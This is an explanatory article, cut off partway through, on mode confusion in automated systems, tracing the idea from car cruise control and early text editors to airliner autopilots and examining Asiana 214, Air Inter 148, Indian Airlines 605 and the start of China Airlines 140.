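# Mode Confusion and Automation Surprises: Why Operators Misjudge What an Automated System Is Doing

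## What is a mode, and how do pilots lose track of one?

Mode confusion occurs when the operator of an automated system is wrong about which mode the system is in or what that mode does. Researchers first studied the problem closely in airline cockpits in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers had taken over much of the moment-to-moment flying and pilots supervised them. The best-known case is Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that hit a sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco in 2013 after its crew lost track of what the automation was doing. Mode confusion also happens in operating theatres, in cars and at home, where it is easiest to see.

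A mode is a setting or state of a machine that determines how it behaves, including how it responds to a given input. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a universal remote control that works a television, a stereo, a cable box and a video recorder. You press "VCR" and start a film, and then the phone rings. You press "mute" and nothing happens, because mute is a television command and the remote is still in VCR mode. The remote has no display and its buttons look the same in every mode, so you have to remember which mode button you pressed last. Modes like these exist because designers add functions without adding buttons to match, so one set of controls has to do several jobs. What a button does then depends on the current mode, which the user may not be able to see.

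### A car that speeds up on the exit ramp

Asaf Degani, one of the two researchers, had a worse experience in his own car. Driving in slow traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten the cruise control, and the car had no indicator to remind him. His exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill into a curve before a busy intersection, so he took his foot off the gas to coast. The cruise control cut back in when his speed fell just below 40. He lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which luckily was empty.

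Andre and Degani divide the driver and the cruise control into five levels of involvement. What lifting off the gas pedal does depends on the level:

| Level | State of the cruise control | Who controls the speed | Effect of lifting off the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Driver | The car keeps slowing |
| 2 | On, with no speed set | Driver | The car keeps slowing |
| 3 | On, with a speed in memory, after the driver has braked | Driver | The car keeps slowing unless the driver presses "resume" |
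| 4 | Engaged, with the driver overriding it on the gas pedal | Driver | The car slows to the set speed, then the cruise control holds it there |
| 5 | Engaged and active | Cruise control | None: the foot is already off the pedal |

Degani was at level 4 and acted as if he were at level 1. Better knowledge of cruise controls would not have prevented the mistake. The switches sit in the same position at level 2 as at level 4, so a driver who understands the system perfectly but doesn't remember setting a speed cannot tell which of two things the car will do next. Andre and Degani deliberately assume no memory because they think drivers should be able to rely on the display instead. This is a strict test, but Degani failed it after ten minutes at 60 miles per hour. The step from level 4 back to level 5 is the only one in the system that happens without the driver pressing something.

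### The equipment in the cockpit

An airliner has several systems of this kind running at once. The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold or reach targets such as an altitude or a heading. The autothrottle sets engine thrust. The flight management system is a computer that directs both to fly a programmed route and vertical profile, on some aircraft from takeoff through landing. The flight director is a set of guidance bars on the main flight display that show the pitch (nose up or down) and bank the automation calculates, for a pilot flying by hand to follow.

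Pilots select autopilot modes and enter targets for speed, heading and altitude on the mode control panel, which usually sits just below the windshield. To find out what the automation is actually doing, they have to look at the flight mode annunciator, a row of short text labels above the main flight display. On a Boeing 777 it has one column for the autothrottle, one for roll (which governs turns) and one for pitch, plus a field that shows whether the autopilot is engaged.

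A modern flight guidance system typically has more than 20 modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, count at least five methods for changing altitude alone, and the pilot has to know how each one flies the aircraft and how to switch between them. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, define a mode as the system's "manner of behavior" and note that each subsystem has its own set, so the status of the whole machine is the combination of all its active modes. Suppose an aircraft has 5 autothrottle modes, 6 roll modes and 10 pitch modes. The pilot has 21 modes to learn, but the aircraft could be in up to 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 combinations, less those the design rules out.

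### Speed from the engines or from the nose

Mode accidents often involve the two ways an aircraft can hold its airspeed. In level flight, the autopilot normally uses pitch, the angle of the nose, to hold the chosen altitude, and the autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold the speed. In a descent with the engines at idle, thrust is fixed, so the automation has to control speed with pitch, lowering the nose to speed up and raising it to slow down. The aircraft then descends at whatever rate keeps it at the target speed.

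Pitch can control only one target at a time. If it is controlling speed, it cannot also keep the aircraft on a particular path down to the runway. If it is controlling the path and the thrust is stuck at idle, nothing is controlling the speed. The mode determines which of these arrangements is in force.

A 777 pilot may have to check three indications to tell whether the automation is controlling speed. The first is the autothrottle label, where "SPD" means that thrust is holding the speed. "HOLD" and "THR" mean that the autothrottle is engaged but is not controlling speed, so the pilot has to check the pitch label, where "FLCH SPD" or "VNAV SPD" means that pitch is controlling it. The pilot also has to check the status field to see whether the autopilot is on, because when it is off, the pitch label describes guidance that the pilot has to follow by hand.

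### How a mode changes

The annunciator shows both active and armed modes. An active mode (green on the 777) is controlling the aircraft now. An armed mode (white) will take over when some condition is met, for example when the aircraft nears a chosen altitude. A pilot who knows the active mode can therefore still be wrong about which mode comes next. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) describes a well-known example. The captain of an MD-88 had set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet. An adjustment to the vertical speed then disarmed the altitude capture mode without the captain knowing, and the aircraft kept climbing.

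Sarter and Woods distinguish three ways for a mode to change. The pilot can command the change. The mode can also change when the aircraft reaches a target, such as an altitude programmed earlier, or when a protection limit triggers the change to stop the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. The last two are indirect mode changes, meaning the operator did not directly command them.

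The same pilot action can have different results at different moments. Sarter and Woods describe a mode called open descent, in which the throttles go to idle, the aircraft holds its speed by adjusting pitch, and the automation ignores any programmed altitude limits. A pilot can enter this mode by selecting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob, which looks like a deliberate choice. Pulling the speed knob also activates it if the aircraft is in a mode called expedite. So does just selecting a lower altitude when the aircraft is within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. This last route contributed to a crash at Bangalore in 1990.

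### Error, confusion, awareness and surprise

Degani's drive home illustrates four terms that recur in this literature. His mode confusion began when he forgot that the cruise control was engaged, and it lasted for miles without doing any harm. Lifting his foot on the ramp was a mode error, an action that would have been right only in the mode he assumed the car was in. The jolt was an automation surprise, which occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something expected. Throughout the drive, he lacked mode awareness, the ability to track the machine's current mode and anticipate its next one.

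Degani and colleagues trace mode problems to three sources: people misidentify the current mode, don't understand how it behaves, or can't predict what the next transition will do. A pilot can therefore read "HOLD" correctly and still be confused, because he wrongly thinks the mode protects the airspeed.

Researchers do not always use these terms this carefully. Andre and Degani call automation surprise an "ill-defined yet commonly used phrase". Bredereke and Lankenau surveyed a decade of work and found it still "surprisingly unclear" what a mode confusion is, so they proposed a mathematical definition. Loose definitions matter when counting cases, because some surprises may have nothing to do with modes. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, mention an aircraft that turned the wrong way over a checkpoint while the autopilot was steering, and swung through more than 45 degrees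 before the pilot acted. They could not tell from the brief report whether the equipment had failed, the crew had set it up badly, or the crew had expected the wrong thing. Much confusion must also pass without surprise, because the flight ends or the mode changes again before the misunderstanding has a visible effect.

When the difference does show, it tends to show late. Bredereke and Lankenau compare a toy machine with a user's mental model of it (the user's understanding of how it behaves) that is missing one mode. The model stops matching the machine at the second input, but the machine does nothing unexpected until the fourth. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report much the same from cockpits. Crews generally discover their mistake from the aircraft's behavior rather than the displays, when it flies past the point where it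 should have started down or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover. They say the risk is greatest when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next is weak.

### From text editors to airliners

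The idea of a mode error comes from office software. Early text editors had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands, and used the same keys in both. In Bravo, an editor from Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, typing "edit" in command mode selected the whole document, deleted it and inserted the letter "t".

In *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste*, Tesler describes his effort in the 1970s to get rid of modes at the same laboratory. His user studies showed that modes caused trouble, and he built a simple editor with very few of them. People who had never used a computer learned it in five minutes. Experienced users of Gypsy, a later editor based on the same principles, needed about two-thirds of the time that experienced users of an older, heavily moded system needed for the same tasks. Gypsy also required fewer keystrokes, so the comparison doesn't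 isolate the effect of losing track of a mode. Tesler accepted that modes can be good in some programs, provided that the program shows the current mode where the user is almost certain to be looking.

The psychologist Donald Norman included mode errors in a general theory of human error. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 slips, his word for actions that people perform without intending them. He classed mode errors as mistakes about the situation, in which a person correctly carries out an intention that would make sense in different circumstances. One man, for example, picked up his ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in". Most of Norman's examples of mode errors came from computers, though he already listed aircraft automatic pilots among the devices whose displays and buttons change meaning with the mode.

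Aviation researchers had by then developed their own concerns about automation. Wiener and Curry, writing for NASA in 1980, thought the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a cockpit function but whether they should, and that flight-deck automation "may have already passed the point of optimality". They based this on accident and incident reports and conversations with crews, not on measurement. But they credited the automatic ground proximity warning with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain. Their first guideline for control tasks was that the operator should easily be able to interpret what the system is doing. They left open two questions that designers still face: whether a system that changes its own configuration should do so and then inform the operator or wait for the operator's acknowledgment, and whether it should give a reason.

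Sarter and Woods argued that Norman's kind of mode error suited a word processor, where the user sets the pace and nothing goes wrong until the user does something. A flight management system keeps flying the aircraft, and can change modes, whether or not anyone touches it. A wrong setting may have no visible effect for a long time. A pilot can therefore go wrong by failing to step in, because the aircraft seems to be in a mode it has already left. Sarter and Woods shifted attention from the mistaken action to mode awareness, which pilots have to maintain all the time, especially in the busiest phases of flight, when modes change fastest.

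*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about the automation's effect on their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. Sarter and Woods quote Wiener's remark that the three most common questions on a highly automated flight deck are "what is it doing?", "why is it doing that?" and "what will it do next?", and add a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?" A typist stuck in command mode had at least pressed the key that led there, but a pilot may have pressed nothing, or may have turned a knob that would have done something different a few hundred feet earlier.

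## What did the autothrottle do on Asiana flight 214?

On 6 July 2013, the pilot flying Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, pressed one button and pulled back two levers, and within seven seconds nothing was controlling the aircraft's speed. Seventy-seven seconds later, the aircraft hit the sea wall in front of runway 28L at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, in 2014. Albright's *Case Study*, a review for other pilots, reprints long extracts from it, with the altitude, speed and mode at each stage of the approach.

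Three pilots were in the cockpit. The pilot flying was a captain with years on the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 who was still training on the 777. The pilot monitoring was an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor. A relief first officer watched from the seat behind them. The weather was good, but the airport's glideslope, the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, was out of service. The pilot flying had never landed a real 777 visually without one, and he told investigators he felt stressed about it.

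### Too high at five miles

Fourteen nautical miles out, the aircraft was close to the normal 3-degree descent path. It was descending in flight level change mode, which the annunciator shows as "FLCH SPD", and the autothrottle was in HOLD. This was harmless because the autopilot was on and was holding the speed by adjusting the aircraft's pitch. The crew had also noticed it. Less than four minutes earlier, according to the cockpit voice transcript in *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation* (Gregor, 2013), the pilot monitoring read out "hold flight level change speed" and the pilot flying answered "check".

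A controller then told them to slow to 180 knots and keep that speed until five miles from the runway. The pilot flying entered the lower speed. Since pitch was controlling speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow down. The descent slowed from 900 feet per minute to 300, and the aircraft drifted above the path. He switched to vertical speed mode ("V/S"), in which pitch holds a chosen rate of descent, and the autothrottle automatically changed from HOLD to SPD. The NTSB found that the rate he chose, 1,000 feet per minute, was too slow even to keep up with the path. He increased it to 1,500 when the pilot monitoring said they seemed high, then went back to 1,000 half a minute later, while they were still several hundred feet too high.

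Around this time he also set the mode control panel to 3,000 feet, the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. Setting this in advance is routine. At five miles the aircraft was 400 feet too high and flying at 174 knots, so the crew had to lose height and speed at the same time.

### Seven seconds

*Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) quotes William Bramble, an NTSB human performance investigator, who thought the pilot flying then selected flight level change to get idle thrust and a faster descent, having forgotten that he had set the altitude to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier. The pilot remembered considering the button but not whether he pressed it. Because the aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, below the selected altitude, the mode moved the thrust levers forward and raised the nose to begin a climb.

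About three seconds later, the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the levers by hand put the autothrottle into HOLD. The new label appeared on both pilots' displays with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed. The pilot flying had not called out his mode selection, as Asiana's procedures required, and the pilot monitoring was busy with the flap lever.

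| Time | Altitude (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Pitch mode / autothrottle mode | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:23:17 | 4,800 | 215 | FLCH SPD / HOLD | They are close to the normal path |
| 11:24:51 | 3,500 | 188 | V/S / SPD | They are "a little high" |
| 11:25:55 | 2,085 | 174 | V/S / SPD | They seem not to realize how high they still are |
| 11:26:26 | 1,550 | 172 | FLCH SPD / THR | The pilot flying apparently expects a faster descent |
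| 11:26:33 | about 1,400 | about 167 | FLCH SPD / HOLD | The autothrottle will take the speed back when he releases the levers |
| 11:27:15 | 500 | 137 | FLCH SPD / HOLD | The autothrottle will now hold 137 knots |
| 11:27:32 | 200 | about 120 | FLCH SPD / HOLD | The pilot monitoring thinks the autothrottle may not be working |
| 11:27:39 | 124 | 114 | FLCH SPD / HOLD | Both know they are low; a warning chime sounds |
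| 11:27:43 | about 90 | about 110 | FLCH SPD / HOLD, then THR | The pilot monitoring calls "speed" and pushes the levers forward |

At 500 feet the approach looked better than it was, because the aircraft was only passing through its 137-knot target speed as it slowed. It was nearly on the path, but it was still descending at 1,200 feet per minute with the engines at idle. The observer had called "sink rate" at least twice in the previous 20 seconds, warning about the descent rather than the speed. The pilot flying kept raising the nose to stop the aircraft sinking below the path, and each increase in pitch reduced the speed further. The speed reached its lowest point, 103 knots, about three seconds before the impact, while the engines were still speeding up from idle. The pilot monitoring called "go around" about two seconds before the impact.

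### Why nothing was holding the speed

In flight level change mode, the autothrottle sets the thrust for a climb or descent, and pitch controls the speed. In a descent, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers back to idle and then goes to HOLD, which removes power from the motors that move them. This is reasonable while pitch is controlling the speed, because the thrust doesn't need to change and the pilot can move the levers without the motors pushing back. The autothrottle also goes to HOLD whenever a pilot overrides the levers in this mode, as the pilot flying did on flight 214.

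The autopilot had been holding the speed until the pilot flying disconnected it. "FLCH SPD" stayed on the display, but it now referred only to the flight director's guidance. The flight director bars on the pilot monitoring's side still showed the pitch that would keep 137 knots, but the pilot flying's bars were soon off, and he was using pitch to aim for the runway.

Albright reprints the NTSB's list of the five ways out of HOLD:

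- The aircraft reaches the selected altitude.
- The pilot selects a new pitch mode or autothrottle mode.
- The pilot turns off the autothrottle's arm switches.
- The pilot pushes the thrust past its limit.
- The autopilot is disconnected and both flight directors are off.

Low airspeed is not on the list. The aircraft also could not reach its selected altitude while descending to land, because that altitude was above it.

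The 777 has a protection against low speed, which pilots call "wake-up". If the autothrottle is armed but not engaged and the airspeed stays below a threshold for one second, the autothrottle engages by itself and restores the selected speed. With the flaps set for this landing, the threshold was 124 knots, eight below the reference landing speed of 132. But an autothrottle in HOLD is already engaged, so the protection does not activate, and in that mode the autothrottle does not respond to a falling speed in any other way.

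The fifth way out of HOLD almost happened. With the autopilot and both flight directors off, no pitch mode is active, so pitch cannot control speed and the autothrottle reverts to SPD. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off on a visual approach and then turning the pilot monitoring's back on. The pilot flying called for this about seven seconds after the autothrottle went to HOLD, but the pilot monitoring turned off only the left switch and left his own on. Both men later said that the pilot monitoring had followed the usual practice, but the recorded data showed otherwise. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of board meeting slides, noted that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention the practice. The pilots therefore had no particular reason to think that the order in which they used the two switches affected the engines.

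### What 777 pilots thought the system did

The pilot flying told investigators that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed as long as it was on. If a pilot overrode the levers, he said, it would take over again when the pilot let go. He thought it made no difference whether he had pressed the flight level change button, because he was flying by hand by then. He also expected full thrust to come on automatically at minimum speed, as it does on the Airbus he used to fly. According to an article from Informa Markets, pulling back on the column to regain the path would have worked on the Airbus, and on the 777 too if the autothrottle had not been in HOLD.

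The pilot misunderstood what a mode does, so reading "HOLD" on the annunciator might not have helped him. He did say he was not confident in his understanding of the system and needed to study it more.

When investigators described the same sequence to other Asiana instructors, one wrongly said the autothrottle would stay in SPD and the levers would advance again after the pilot released them. Another didn't know, and two answered correctly. A contract instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots in the 777 simulator since 2006 said he hadn't known that HOLD lacked low-speed protection until Boeing updated the manual in 2012. We can't estimate how common the misunderstanding was from a handful of interviews at one airline, held after the crash had made the answer important.

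### Pilots or design?

The NTSB gave the probable cause as four failures by the crew. They mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, they did not monitor the airspeed adequately, and they delayed the go-around after they knew they were low and slow. It listed five contributing factors:

- the complexities of the autothrottle and autopilot flight director systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately
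- the crew's nonstandard communication and coordination when using those systems
- the pilot flying's inadequate training in visual approaches
- the instructor's inadequate supervision
- fatigue

The pilots were still on Korean time and flew the approach at an hour when they would normally have been asleep. Fatigue probably made the other problems worse, though nobody can say by how much.

Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to watch the speed and should have abandoned the landing. But KQED reported that the airline also argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the plane fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to maintain speed after a pilot put it in HOLD. Asiana also called the low-speed warning "inadequate" and said inconsistent logic had disabled the minimum-speed protection, according to AINonline's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's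 Autothrottle Design* (2014).

Wings Magazine's *Pilot mismanagement cause of Flight 214 crash* (2014) reports that Boeing rejected the board's criticism of the autothrottle and pointed to the 777's safety record. Boeing has a good case. Nothing malfunctioned, the display correctly showed HOLD for more than a minute, Boeing's operating manual described the exception, and the airspeed was displayed to both pilots throughout. Asiana's chief pilot knew about the exception but said that the airline's 777 training did not cover it. Roger Cox, another NTSB investigator quoted by Rosenkrans, said that one of Asiana's ground instructors had warned a class that included the pilot flying. The instructor called the behavior an "anomaly". Asiana did not change its own manuals or ask Boeing about it.

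The board members were less inclined to blame only the crew than the formal cause suggests. WGBH's *NTSB* (2014) reported Acting Chairman Christopher Hart's remark that designers, in trying to make up for human unreliability, had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types". Robert Sumwalt, who filed a partial dissent, told the hearing that he did not believe this was "a case of crew competency", FlightGlobal reported. In his view, the accident began with the pilot's expectation, shared by many others, that the aircraft would do something it was not designed to do. The head of 777 training at a very large airline had told him that, before the crash, pilots did not understand the behavior well at all.

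The autothrottle's logic explains how a trained captain could switch off speed control without knowing it, but not why two pilots with working airspeed displays let the speed fall from 137 to about 120 knots before either noticed. Bramble connected the two by pointing out that people check a value less often when they think the automation is controlling it, especially when they are busy. He estimated that the pilot monitoring took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and that the pilot flying took at least 24.

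The pilot flying also made the loss of speed harder to notice by failing to adjust the trim, which relieves the force a pilot has to apply to the control column. He was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force at the normal approach speed, so the few extra pounds needed as the aircraft slowed were hard to feel. Albright thinks the pilot cannot have had a hand on the thrust levers, because he would have felt that they were at idle.

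### Warnings from the 787

Sumwalt's best evidence came from a 2010 flight of a Boeing 787, whose autothrottle logic is essentially the same as the 777's. A test pilot for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), who had 500 hours in the 777, was alarmed to find that the autothrottle did not maintain the speed in flight level change and HOLD. He had expected it to add thrust automatically. He saw the speed falling, let it continue for a while to see what would happen, and then added thrust himself. He had much the same false belief as the Asiana pilot, but he was watching the airspeed and had time to recover.

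He reported his concern within the FAA. The European regulator, EASA, flew the 787 in 2011 and also took up the issue. It accepted that certification did not require the wake-up feature, but said pilots might find it inconsistent that the feature worked in some modes and not in others. Boeing responded with clearer guidance in the 787 manuals. For the 777, Sumwalt said, "nothing was done". That may be slightly too strong, since the simulator instructor at Asiana said he had learned of the exception from a 777 manual update in 2012. Boeing did not change the logic itself. Pilots already called the problem the "FLCH trap", according to AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014).

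### What became of the recommendations

The board made 27 recommendations, many of them about firefighting and rescue. Seven of those to the FAA concerned automation. In its letter to that agency, NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the board asked it to:

- require Boeing to improve 777 training on autothrottle modes and wake-up, and require airlines to use it (two recommendations)
- require Boeing to add a demonstration of when the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection, and require airlines to use that as well (two recommendations)
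- convene experts to find the best ways of teaching crews how automated systems work
- carry out a special design review of how the 777 controls airspeed, and use it to help manufacturers make their systems more intuitive
- have a panel write design requirements for a low-energy alert

According to AirlineReporter, the two recommendations to Boeing concerned a warning in the 777 manual and an alert suited to the phase of flight. In its letter to Asiana, *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked for stricter callouts, experienced instructors to supervise new ones, more manual flying, and guidance to turn off both flight directors if the crew is not following them on a visual approach. By 2015 the airline had added straight-in visual approaches to its training.

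The low-energy alert has the best-documented history. "Energy" means speed and height together, with some allowance for how long the engines take to respond. The accident aircraft had a low-airspeed alert, but its designers intended it to prevent stalls in cruise. It sounded 11 seconds before impact, about the last moment a go-around could have worked according to the NTSB's performance study, leaving the crew no time to react.

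In 2018 the FAA gave the task to the Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group, made up of regulators, manufacturers and pilots. The group had already written two reports on low-airspeed alerts, the second four months before the crash, and neither had led to new operating requirements. Its third report, *Low Energy Alerting* (2021), proposed a rule requiring "a timely low energy alert" in any normal landing configuration. The alert would have to work in every combination of manual and automatic flight, and come early enough for a qualified crew to recover without exceptional skill or alertness. Manufacturers could combine it with automatic protection, such as an increase in thrust.

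No one in the group dissented, and the FAA's advisory committee accepted its report unanimously in March 2021. But the proposal covers only new designs and some major changes to existing ones, so it would not require airlines to fit the alert to the 777s they already fly. In September 2025, twelve years after the crash, the page for the FAA's *Low Energy Alerting Final Report* (2021) still listed the recommendation as open.

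In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, the FAA has since ordered software changes on the 787, partly because of "possible deficiencies in low airspeed protections". The order followed incidents of faulty autothrottle behavior during abandoned landings. The FAA did not connect the order with Asiana 214, where the autothrottle behaved as designed.

### Which single change would have prevented the crash?

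The 3,000-foot setting was probably not the decisive error. If the pilot flying had selected an altitude below the aircraft, flight level change would have moved the levers to idle, as he wanted, and the autothrottle would have gone to HOLD on its own. He would still have had to disconnect the autopilot to land by hand, and with one flight director on he would have been in the same position. He would have been less startled, which might have helped, but the speed would have been no better protected.

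A better descent earlier would have helped more. Test pilots from Boeing and the FAA flew the last five miles in a simulator. Starting from the accident aircraft's height, they found it difficult to stabilize the approach by 500 feet and could do so only by exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate. They managed it consistently when they started at the same speed but on the correct path. A crew on that path would have had little reason to select flight level change.

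A callout of "flight level change" might have drawn the pilot monitoring's attention to the display. Whether that would have prevented the crash depends on what he thought HOLD did, and some of his fellow instructors misunderstood that mode.

The crew could also have avoided the crash by going around at 500 feet, 35 seconds before impact. Asiana's rules required a go-around because the plane was descending too fast with too little thrust. But the NTSB cited industry figures showing that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing.

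Turning off the second flight director is the smallest change that would have restored speed control. The NTSB concluded that the autothrottle would then have held 137 knots, and it would have done so even if nobody in the cockpit had understood why. But this safeguard depended on an informal habit that was not in the manual and that failed on this flight.

A wake-up function that worked in HOLD would have increased thrust without any action by the crew. Thrust would have started to increase when the speed fell through 124 knots, at roughly 230 feet and about 20 seconds before the impact. That was about 13 seconds before the pilot monitoring pushed the levers forward. The NTSB found that a go-around begun 11 seconds before the impact would probably have kept the aircraft off the ground, but the comparison is inexact because wake-up only restores the selected speed and does not command a full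 go-around. A wake-up function that worked in HOLD is the only one of these changes that would have protected a crew who were wrong about the mode and were not looking at the airspeed.

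## Which other air accidents turned on a misread mode?

The pilot flying Asiana 214 misunderstood what a mode did. In other accidents, crews thought the aircraft was in a different mode, or read the mode correctly but still crashed. The table sorts six flights by the kind of mismatch between the crew and the automation. Five crashed, and the sixth, at Bristol, took off safely with too little thrust. No pilot survived the four crashes from 1990 to 2009, so those crews' beliefs are inferred from the recordings.

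| Kind of mismatch | Flight | What the crew believed | What the machine was doing | What the displays showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same digits, two modes | Air Inter 148, Strasbourg, 1992 | Probably that they had set a 3.3-degree descent | Descending at 3,300 feet per minute | "-33" instead of "-3.3"; centred guidance bars |
| Indirect mode change | Indian Airlines 605, Bangalore, 1990 | At first, that the engines were holding the speed | Keeping the engines at idle | Idle and open descent labels, which the crew read |
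| Pilot against autopilot | China Airlines 140, Nagoya, 1994 | That pushing the control column would take them down to the runway | Trimming the tail for a climb | A go-around label, which the captain noticed |
| Faulty sensor | Turkish Airlines 1951, Amsterdam, 2009 | That the autothrottle would hold the approach speed | Keeping the engines at idle, as if for touchdown | "RETARD", and a falling airspeed |
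| Command with no effect | Emirates 521, Dubai, 2016 | That the engines were speeding up for a climb | Keeping the engines at idle | "IDLE", unchanged |
| Armed mode taken for an active one | Boeing 737-800, Bristol, 2024 | That the autothrottle was setting take-off thrust | Leaving the thrust levers where they were | An armed mode, and engine readings below target |

### The same digits in two modes

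On the night of 20 January 1992, Air Inter 148, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg, hit a mountain about ten nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The approach had no glideslope, so the crew had to set the descent themselves. The captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees, which is about 800 feet per minute at approach speed, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

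The A320's autopilot can fly a descent at a set vertical speed or a set angle. A button in the middle of the mode control panel switches between the two, and both use the same knob and window, some distance to the right. At the time, the window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute and "-3.3" meant 3.3 degrees, according to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*. The window also showed the mode, but in letters a third the size of the digits. Another button, beside the knob, was identical to the mode button but switched the altitude reading to metres.

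The other displays gave the crew little help. The annunciator showed the active mode and boxed it for ten seconds after a change. The main flight display showed the selected speed, heading and altitude, but not the selected descent value. The flight director bars were centred, which normally means all is well, because the aircraft was doing exactly what had been set on the panel. The vertical speed needle did reach the end of its scale, at 2,000 feet per minute, and turned amber for roughly the last 40 seconds.

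Neither pilot reacted to it. They were trying to line up with the runway after a turn that was too tight, and nearly everything they said was about their sideways position. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain noticed that the speed was too high and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why it was rising. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot had 61. Air Inter had not fitted a ground proximity warning system, which would have sounded about 18 seconds before impact.

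The investigators never proved that the captain had the wrong mode. In the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), they kept three explanations:

- The captain forgot to change modes, or pressed the wrong button.
- He knew he was in vertical speed mode but mechanically dialled the "3.3" from his briefing.
- He did everything correctly, and a faulty button or a corrupted value sent the wrong command to the autopilot.

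The investigators thought a fault very improbable. Airline reports suggested that pilots confused the modes, and took some time to notice, about once in 100,000 flying hours. The one known fault that corrupted the selected value occurred about once in a million hours. These figures are rough, and the investigators warned that such reports always undercount. If the captain dialled the number from memory, he was not confused about the mode, but the shared window would have made his mistake just as hard to notice.

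The investigators also could not show that the layout alone had caused the crash, but they thought it made this mistake easy to make and hard to spot. Two other crews had made similar errors and found out only when the ground proximity warning sounded. In its *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993), the Commission of Investigation asked for the descent target to appear on the main display and for the panel to use unambiguous units. Airbus later added two zeros to the window, so that a pilot who selects 3,300 feet per minute now sees "-3300".

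### A descent mode nobody asked for

Two years earlier, on 14 February 1990, another A320 had crashed in clear weather on a golf course 2,800 feet short of the runway at Bangalore. Ninety-two of the 146 people on Indian Airlines 605 died. The aircraft had gone into open descent, a mode that keeps the engines at idle.

Of the three ways into that mode, the easiest to take by accident is choosing a lower altitude while the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target, because the pilot doesn't have to pull a knob. About 35 seconds before impact, the captain, who was flying by hand, asked for a vertical speed of 700 feet per minute. The check pilot probably turned the altitude knob instead of the vertical speed knob and set an altitude of 700 feet. Bangalore is nearly 3,000 feet above sea level, so the aircraft could never reach its new target and would not leave the mode on its own.

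This account is the most likely, but not certain. Bhat, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded in *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* (1990) that it was impossible to identify why the mode had engaged. He discussed use of the wrong knob as one of several possible explanations. The Indian government accepted his finding on the cause of the crash, but called use of the wrong knob the most probable explanation for the mode engaging.

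Bhat also thought that the crew knew which mode they were in. Some seconds after the mode engaged, the check pilot told the captain, "you are descending on idle/open descent". In Bhat's view, the pilots then spent the remaining time trying to find out why, when they should have pushed the thrust levers forward. The speed fell from 132 knots to 106, and the pilots did not act on the automatic callouts of 400, 300 and 200 feet. Applying go-around thrust as late as nine seconds before impact would have saved the aircraft.

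The pilots could also have made the engines hold the speed again by switching off both flight directors while flying by hand, as the FAA's *Airbus A320-231* explains. Bhat found that one of them had probably tried to switch off the second flight director, but it stayed on. Twenty-three years later, the Asiana crew, flying a different manufacturer's aircraft, left one flight director on.

The A320 also has a protection that adds full thrust when the wing nears a stall. It triggered less than seven seconds before impact, too late for the engines to respond. Bhat thought pilots had "a false sense of faith" in this protection. The government rejected that finding, arguing that pilots' training explained the feature clearly. That is a weak reply, since pilots can get a clear explanation and still rely on the system too much. Mode confusion explains at most how the engines came to be at idle, not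 why two pilots who knew they were at idle failed to watch their speed. The A320's thrust levers do not move when the autothrottle changes the thrust, so the captain could not have felt the change through his hand.

### Pilot and autopilot pulling in opposite directions

At Nagoya on 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines 140, an Airbus A300-600, was flying a normal approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. The autothrottle added thrust, and the aircraft levelled off above the glideslope. The captain noticed and told him to disengage go-around mode, but the crew failed to do so. They then engaged the autopilot, possibly hoping it would return them to the glideslope.

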